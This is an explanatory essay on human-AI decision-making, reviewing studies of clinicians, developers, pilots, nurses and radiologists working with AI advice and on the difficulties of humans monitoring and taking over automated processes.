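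Wu and colleagues then reviewed the chat transcripts, which covered 222 cases in which a physician had consulted the assistant. Two things stand out:

- GPT-5.4 had often recommended an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan. The advice reached the physician's screen and went no further.
- Physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. If they had simply added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

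Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher, so longer conversations alone would probably not have recovered the lost advice. An interface that checked the written plan against the conversation might have recovered it.

The physicians may have left out some of the advice on purpose. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which they may not have seen as their job to spell out, although the instructions asked them to. The AI grader that compared the plans with the lists was also strict. It often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it, which favours a model that writes out every step. The score for combined plans was calculated, since nobody in the trial wrote a plan that way. Still, it fits the theory that pairs can gain when the partners make different mistakes, and it suggests that the physicians'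 weak step was selecting advice.

In a 2026 study of writing, physicians and a chatbot did better together than either did alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for simulated end-of-life situations in intensive care, written by physicians alone, by a chatbot alone, or by physicians revising the chatbot's drafts. Raters preferred the revised drafts on medical validity and on empathy, which healthcare professionals and laypeople rated separately. On five-point scales, the revised drafts scored 0.3 points higher than the physicians' own for validity and 1.1 points higher for empathy.

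This is a creation task, the type on which pairs did best in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the two partners contributed at different stages. But the evidence is limited because the study took place at a single centre and used invented scenarios. It also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's text from that of drafting and revising in two steps, which might also help a physician working alone.

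### Programmers on their own projects

Scores on written cases don't show whether AI helps people with their everyday work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers, each a regular contributor to a large open-source project. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code.

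The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had therefore defined the work before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which AI can increase without any more work getting done.

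Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they could choose to work without AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was about the effect of AI. Many reports of productivity gains rest on asking people how much time they saved, and this result suggests that such estimates may be unreliable.

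The developers recorded their screens, and Becker and colleagues labelled a sample of the recordings by activity. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and project knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model could not infer without information about the data the code would handle. Another compared the AI to a newcomer to the project and complained that it edited the wrong places. The developers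 lost more time on tasks they knew well and found the AI most useful on unfamiliar ones.

This evidence suggests that unwritten knowledge mattered, but it comes mainly from interviews and notes, and the researchers sometimes asked leading questions. The comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar tasks involved too few tasks to be conclusive. The trial did not directly test the effect of unwritten knowledge by giving the model the missing knowledge for a random half of the tasks and seeing whether the slowdown shrank.

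The trial also had no condition in which AI worked alone. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, but didn't meet the projects' requirements for documentation, tests or style, so a person still had to finish the work at that time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results the following February:

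| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup of about the same size. Both new intervals include zero, but METR considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its figures understate the effect. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150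 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Agents caused another problem, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the original task had taken. These developers were checking in on the tool instead of working alongside it, and the hours spent on a task no longer measured the effort it took.

After the follow-up, the 2025 slowdown still stands as a result about early-2025 tools, but it should not be used to predict the effects of current ones. The follow-up also shows that such trials become difficult to run once people depend on the technology. METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the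 time the staff actually spent implied that they had worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. Developers in the second trial said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had an agent. Time saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than time saved on one that had to be done.

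### How an average can hide harm

A person working with a machine can do better on average and still do much worse whenever the machine is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), of Ohio State University, tested this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, forty years after Woods criticised the builders of diagnostic programs. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitor ten simulated patients and rate, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each would soon need emergency care. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

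Every participant saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and worked under four conditions: with no AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant data, and with both. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the prediction was misleading.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages are changes in how well the ratings fitted the patients, not shares of patients misjudged. The notes had little influence even when their data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

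Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each accurate prediction improves nurses' performance by 55% and each badly wrong one reduces it by 100%. If nine in ten predictions are accurate and the rest badly wrong, performance improves by about 40% on average. If eight in ten are accurate, it still improves by 24%, and the average effect turns negative only when more than about 35% of predictions are badly wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system at either accuracy, though its nurses would do much worse than before with the patients the algorithm misread. Testing the algorithm alone would show how often it was wrong, but not that the nurses would follow it on patients they could have judged correctly themselves.

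A study of dermatology published the following year makes the same pattern visible in individual decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians with an assistant that answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. The published counts allow a breakdown by whether the assistant was right:

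| Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (644) | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Assistant wrong (92) | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All (736) | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

With the assistant's help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points, and only one of the 46 got worse. But on the questions the assistant got wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. The assistant alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, a higher share than the physicians got right with its help. They ended up wrong in 67 decisions where the assistant had been right, and right in only 31 where it had been wrong.

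Physicians were more likely to follow the assistant when they thought a source supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When physicians started with the wrong answer and the assistant had the right one, they switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. When physicians were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support for the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

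The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so some may have called it supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The numbers are also small. Even so, the result helps to reconcile the 2026 meta-analysis, in which pairs gained more when the AI explained itself, with the nurse study, in which explanations did not protect anyone. Explanations can increase the average gain by making people readier to accept advice, which is mostly right, while doing little to help them reject wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fix this.

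### Designing the comparison

To find out whether AI helps people, researchers need to fix the tasks in advance, then assign the same kinds of tasks at random to people with and without AI. METR's first trial did both. Its second showed that researchers must also track who refuses to take part and which tasks never enter the trial. When people can choose whether to use the AI, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, researchers should compare the groups as assigned, regardless of who used it. Physicians in that study who used the AI did better than those who did not, but they may also have been more skilled or had easier cases.

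Testing for complementarity also requires a condition in which the machine answers the same cases alone and the same graders score its answers. Without this, a study like that of Chanda and colleagues looks like a plain success. Because everyone in their design answers alone first and then sees the assistant, it also needs a control group that takes a second look without AI. The lack of this group probably matters little here, since physicians corrected their mistakes only on questions that the assistant had answered correctly.

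A test can reveal harm from bad advice only if it includes enough cases on which the machine is wrong and researchers report those cases separately. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor versions of the AI's performance. But if a test contains many more wrong predictions than nurses would see in a hospital, participants may become more suspicious than working nurses, and the test could understate the danger.

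Laboratory studies also leave out how people change over months of using AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages do not cover learning or skill retention, and a physician who relies on an AI assistant every day may not remain as good as those whom researchers tested without one. Their 2024 analysis could not include tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because it needed a score for each working alone.

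Even "AI alone" conditions usually depend on people. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the cases began as letters from primary care doctors who had already seen the patient and decided what was relevant and what to ask. Specialists then reviewed each case, and the researchers added clarifying details where something was missing, which they say may have raised the scores of both models and physicians. In a clinic, someone has to notice those details and ask the patient about them before a model can use them.

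## Who judges first, and which cases reach a person

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't leaves open how the designer should bring the two together. A person who still makes decisions, instead of watching a machine make them, can come in at different moments:

- The person judges the case first, and the machine then comments on that judgment.
- The person sees the machine's answer first, then accepts, changes or rejects it.
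- The person sets limits, such as a maximum cost, and asks the machine for options within them.
- The machine sorts the cases, and the person sees only some of them or looks harder at some than at others.

The same software can often support all of these arrangements. A program that diagnoses pumps could show its answer immediately, or only after the technician has entered their own.

### Four stages of automation

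Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, whereas engineers had often placed the whole machine on a single scale.

A hospital infusion pump shows why one rating of automation is not enough. A nurse reads the chart and chooses the drug and the rate, and the pump then delivers the drug for hours without help. The pump is almost fully automatic at the last stage, carrying out the action, but does nothing at the third, choosing the action. A vibration sensor that only draws a graph for a factory technician automates the collection of information, and the technician does the rest.

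For the decision stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale based on 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

In slides that NASA published, later researchers drew on this way of thinking to argue that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the machine works correctly and greater problems when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning are more cautious. They agree with Kaber that models based on the stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

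The stage model also leaves out timing. A program that displays its diagnosis before the technician looks at the pump gets the same rating at every stage as one that displays it afterwards. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the level of automation and when a machine gets control as separate items among the choices that can significantly affect joint performance.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planner

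Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, kept the first two stages the same and varied how much the computer did at the third. The task was to reroute an aircraft in flight, which crews, air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers do together when a storm or mechanical fault disrupts the original plan.

The planner used two screens. One had a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the fuel, timing and turbulence along a route and compared up to four routes. Layton and colleagues built three versions:

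- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The computer then worked out the arrival time, the fuel left and the best altitudes.
- **Route on request.** The pilot could also choose a destination and the worst turbulence and precipitation he would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The planner also displayed a route as soon as the case began, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot could still sketch routes or change the limits.

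The thirty volunteers were male airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues assigned ten at random to each version and trained them for about an hour and a half. Each pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to the Chicago area | Took the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
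| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Went south, which used more fuel | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues chose the third case because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way to San Antonio, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When a pilot set the limits to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms in Texas. Such storms can grow and merge quickly, but the computer treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap as clear air. When a pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found a safer route to the west.

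Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched routes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says one design caused "four times as many" pilots to accept a poor plan. That phrase makes a difference of three pilots sound large. If the design had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about three times in ten.

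The pilots who took the eastern route did more than follow the screen. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for a route. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. That left only the eastern route, which they accepted without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One later told the researchers he would have preferred the western route.

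One sketcher reached the same poor route with no suggestion from the computer. For each leg, he picked the next point that was farther from the nearest storm, and he never compared the eastern and western routes. He too said later that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

The first case offers better evidence of how the designs changed people's thinking. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten sketchers stayed farther from it than the computer's route did, while nine of ten in each of the other groups took the computer's route. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To draw the leg past the storm, sketchers had to zoom in and choose between two points, one of which took them close to the forecast storm area. As they chose, they began to wonder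 whether the storm might move farther than predicted. Most of the others looked at a finished line on a national map and thought it seemed fine.

Layton and colleagues judged every route in this case reasonable, so the sketchers' extra caution did not make them right. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but admitted that they had not foreseen this effect.

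Drawing routes by hand led some pilots to a worse choice in the second case, where a storm blocked the way and they could pass north or south. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their routes by hand went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north.

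The fourth case had no clearly correct answer. The northern route saved 368 pounds of fuel and about three minutes, but the storm was drifting northeast, and a third of the pilots thought a southern route was worth the extra fuel and time. A computer that displayed only the fastest route would have made that judgment for the pilots.

Sketching therefore protected pilots by making them look at the weather next to each leg. It did not prevent them from searching too narrowly, and it made good routes harder to find. So Layton and colleagues rejected the rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They suggested that the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They had not tested this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

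In the other three cases, every route the pilots chose was acceptable. Whether automatic suggestions are worth having therefore depends on how often cases like the third occur and how much worse it is to fly between two thunderstorms than to burn 3% more fuel. An experiment with one bad suggestion in four cannot show how often such cases occur in practice.

### The same test with dispatchers

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, using a method that the NASA report *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes as identical. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, then analysed all 57 participants. They concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's work on a problem influences how the person understands the situation as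 well as how they compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

They studied brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when a case lies outside what the designers foresaw. They gave four causes. Designers may fail to anticipate every situation, knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money, misjudge how their system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The planner's treatment of forecasts was the kind of simplification that designers accept knowingly. The usual remedy is to have a person make the final decision, but the experiments show that this works less well if the person sees the machine's answer too soon.

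The arrangement they tested has since come into everyday use. In *Aerospace America*, Kwon describes AI software that helps some airline dispatchers plan routes by searching weather, congestion and other data faster than a person can.

### The order of advice in medical diagnosis

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice protects them from early influence. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormal findings in X-rays with help from an AI tool. In one arrangement, they saw the AI's findings from the start. In the other, they recorded a provisional answer first.

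Radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, although disagreement is a good reason to ask for one. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

In the review formula, judging first raised both c and f, which helps with a weak machine but can lower accuracy with a strong one. The study is old by AI standards and included only 19 people, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

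Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, first released in 2025. In their trial, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its assessment either before or after the clinician's own. The model then wrote a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point.

Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point gap between the two orders was too small to show that either was better. In both orders, clinicians had to deal with a summary listing their disagreements with the AI. This summary may have mattered more than the order, but the trial had no version without it to test this.

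The protection from judging first can be limited. The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested also answered first, and still gave up many correct answers when the assistant was wrong. The pilots' experiment suggests that judging first sometimes works because the person looks at evidence they could have skipped if they had been given an answer. A radiologist who types a quick guess to unlock the AI's findings gets little of that benefit.

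### An adviser that runs in the background

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, put the clinician's judgment first without adding a step. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the system. Clinicians filled in the electronic record as usual, and at set points in the visit, software sent the notes to a language model to check. The model returned green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician could open or ignore, or red, which opened a window that the clinician had to look at before going on. The clinician still made every decision, whichever signal appeared.

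This combines two of the positions above. The clinician judges first, and the machine selects cases by interrupting only when it detects a serious problem.

The study covered 39,849 patient visits in 15 clinics, and the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the adviser. Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

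The result is unusual because it comes from routine care, where Penda's clinicians had to gather the facts themselves, instead of from written cases. It has three weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the research. Reviewers judged what clinicians had written, so better notes could look like better care. The study also found no statistically significant difference in patient outcomes, though it was not designed to settle that question, since most primary care patients recover whichever treatment they get.

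The number of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell clearly only after Penda began to coach clinicians, measure their use of the adviser and appoint colleagues to promote it. Over time, clinicians with the adviser also triggered fewer red signals in the first place, which suggests that they learned from it. A program that answers first gives people fewer chances to learn in this way, because it can't flag the mistakes they would have made.

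A model that alerts the clinician only when something seems wrong can miss a dangerous mistake. The clinician then sees green and may take it as approval. The study's average can hide those visits, as can the averages for the nurses and the dermatologists.

### One reader or two

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Two normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that routine or one in which AI scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations.

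Gommers and colleagues reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading detected 73.8%, with no more false alarms. The percentages count the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next:

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
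|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first row. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, which could be chance. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these are probably cancers that the AI helped to find years before they would otherwise have appeared. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Later rounds of screening should show how many of the 65 were of each kind, because cancers found early will be missing from the next round's count.

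It is clearer that AI reduced the work. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 of the women, Lång and colleagues (2023) counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, or 44% fewer with AI.

A person still looked at every image, so this arrangement was milder than one in which a machine decides the easy cases alone. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist could still find it, but there was no second reader. Moving the second reader's time to the riskiest tenth or so of the scale did no measurable harm in the trial, and the AI's marks presumably made up for some of the lost attention. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the routing, because the women in the AI group got both.

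It also had no group in which radiologists read the image before seeing the marks. The routing gain would be compatible with either order.

### What judging first costs

Judging first adds the most work where a person would otherwise accept a ready answer quickly. It added almost none for Penda's clinicians, who had to examine the patient and write the notes anyway. It added more for the pilots. Two of those who sketched their own routes made six attempts each in the third case, and Layton and colleagues warned that in an emergency this searching could use up time the crew does not have.

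Routing can limit the extra time needed for judging first to the cases where it helps. In the earlier example, the machine flags 200 of 1,000 cases, including 80 of its 100 errors, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. Suppose that judging first takes the reviewer two more minutes per case and raises those rates to 55% and 6%, both changes in the direction that Fogliato and colleagues found.

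| | Judge first on all 1,000 cases | Judge first on the 200 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | About 33 hours | Under 7 hours |
| Extra errors corrected | 15 | 12 |
| Extra right answers spoiled | 9 | About 1 |
| Net gain in right answers | 6 | About 11 |

Judging first on every case takes five times as long as judging first on only the flagged cases, and gains less. If judging first raised the second rate to 8% instead of 6%, doing it on every case would reduce the number of right answers by 12, while doing it on only the flagged cases would still add about eight.

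The rates are invented, and the time saved depends on the flags being good. The flags would have failed in the pilots' third case. The planner treated the forecast as certain, so a system that asked for an independent judgment only when the computer was unsure would have shown the pilot the poor eastern route without asking for one. A designer can guard against this by also requiring an independent judgment on a random sample of unflagged cases. This takes a little more time, but it measures how often the machine is wrong in cases it doesn't flag.

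## The person as monitor of an automated process

Some machines, such as autopilots and chemical plant controllers, run a process continuously. They observe, choose and act by themselves while a person watches for trouble and takes over when it comes. The technician had this job when the program controlled the pump. The job combines several things that people do badly, although engineers often regard the monitor as a safeguard. Bainbridge explained these difficulties in 1983, using examples from process plants and flight decks.

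### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. These designers can automate only what they know how to, so the operator gets whatever is left. This can be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about how to support. In nearly every automated plant, operators have two of these tasks: checking that the automatic system is working, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it is not.

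Monitoring is hard because failures are rare. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

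If a plant uses a computer because it weighs more variables faster than a person can, even an alert operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the designers thought inadequate for the job.

Taking over requires three things that monitoring wears away:

- **Skill in handling the process.** An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use. An operator who is out of practice may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.
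- **Knowledge of how the process behaves.** People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they retain little of what they learn only in a classroom.
- **A picture of the current state.** Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has to act on an alarm does not have that time.

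Something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The first people to monitor automated plants had also run them by hand, but later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

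The argument applies to processes that people cannot simply switch off but that may give them some time to act, such as an aircraft in flight. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown, which would suit a pump with a spare beside it. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

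### Watching for something that rarely happens

In Norman Mackworth's experiments, which Bainbridge cited, observers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial. They had to report the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by 10–15% within about half an hour and then declined more slowly.

This supports a weaker claim than Bainbridge's, since the observers still noticed most of the jumps. But a monitor in a well-run plant may wait months for a failure, and the signal may be much less clear than a double jump.

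Besides boredom, the explanation includes complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means following a machine's output while giving too little weight to other evidence, as many of the nurses in the Ohio State experiment did with the red bar. A complacent technician doesn't check the pump's temperature, while one with automation bias may see that the temperature contradicts the program and still follow the program.

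Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

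The participants could evidently monitor well enough, but they attended to the tasks that needed them and neglected the one that seemed to run without them. This is a reasonable way to divide attention, which may be why telling people to be vigilant does little good. Giving monitors other work during quiet hours is likely to make their monitoring worse.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pump slowly loses pressure, a controller may speed it up to compensate, and the outlet reading stays normal until the pump can go no faster. Bainbridge warned that such failures may not become apparent until they are beyond control, and recommended that the automatic system also monitor unusual changes in the variables. She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual decline under stress, though an advantage in people, makes a machine's failure harder to notice.

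### Taking over after the machine fails

People tend to perform poorly when they take over an automated process after a period of watching it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and often explain it by a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in a process, what it means and what will happen next.

In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought awareness was lower most likely because participants had changed from working out the answer to receiving it. The amount of control a person kept made a large difference.

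*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed this up by testing several ways of dividing the work between people and the machine, with 30 participants. Having the machine carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery harder after a failure.

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether this trade-off holds generally. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the result the lumberjack effect ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more at any of the four stages of its work or takes on later stages. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments by ranking the degrees of automation within each one and correlating the ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rises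 with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when the person has to take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

The harm appeared to be concentrated at the boundary between machines that only analyse information and machines that also choose the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for taking over was −0.90, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks because only two of them measured taking over. The correlations also show only the direction of the effects, so a machine that delays people by one second after a failure could get the same score as one that delays them by a minute.

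Most participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts in the task. Jamieson and Skraaning think this matters because complex plants differ in kind from simple systems, with behaviour that emerges from the whole plant and is hard to predict.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and their performance in failures did not get worse.

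Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The automation never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, while the computer that helped crews with their procedures kept working. A working aid could be expected to help people deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
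- The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is the most important. The simulator study is good evidence that more automation can help skilled crews when the plant fails, but it does not show what those crews would do if the automation itself failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that there are few experiments with real operators and that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

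Other studies of professionals and students have not settled the matter. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) ran simulations with 16 certified controllers for the US Federal Aviation Administration. More automation lowered the controllers' situation awareness, though on some measures awareness was lowest with the intermediate version. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers higher with more automation. People can therefore perform better despite lower awareness, as long as the tools work.

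*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The association is too weak for measuring awareness to replace directly testing how well a person takes over from the automation.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two would come too close. Each version failed on six of 30 conflicts.

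Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, but they fixed a similar share of them. An aircraft at 510 knots, one of the speeds in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required five-mile separation. The delay could therefore matter, but mainly if the person notices a conflict late.

The students were less likely to fix a missed conflict when they reported more work or more fatigue than was usual for them, so boredom does not explain their failures. They were more likely to fix one when they trusted the automation more than usual. The experiment did not replicate the same group's earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down. Because a failure occurred about every 15 minutes, the experiment is also better evidence about taking over from automation than about monitoring it for rare failures.

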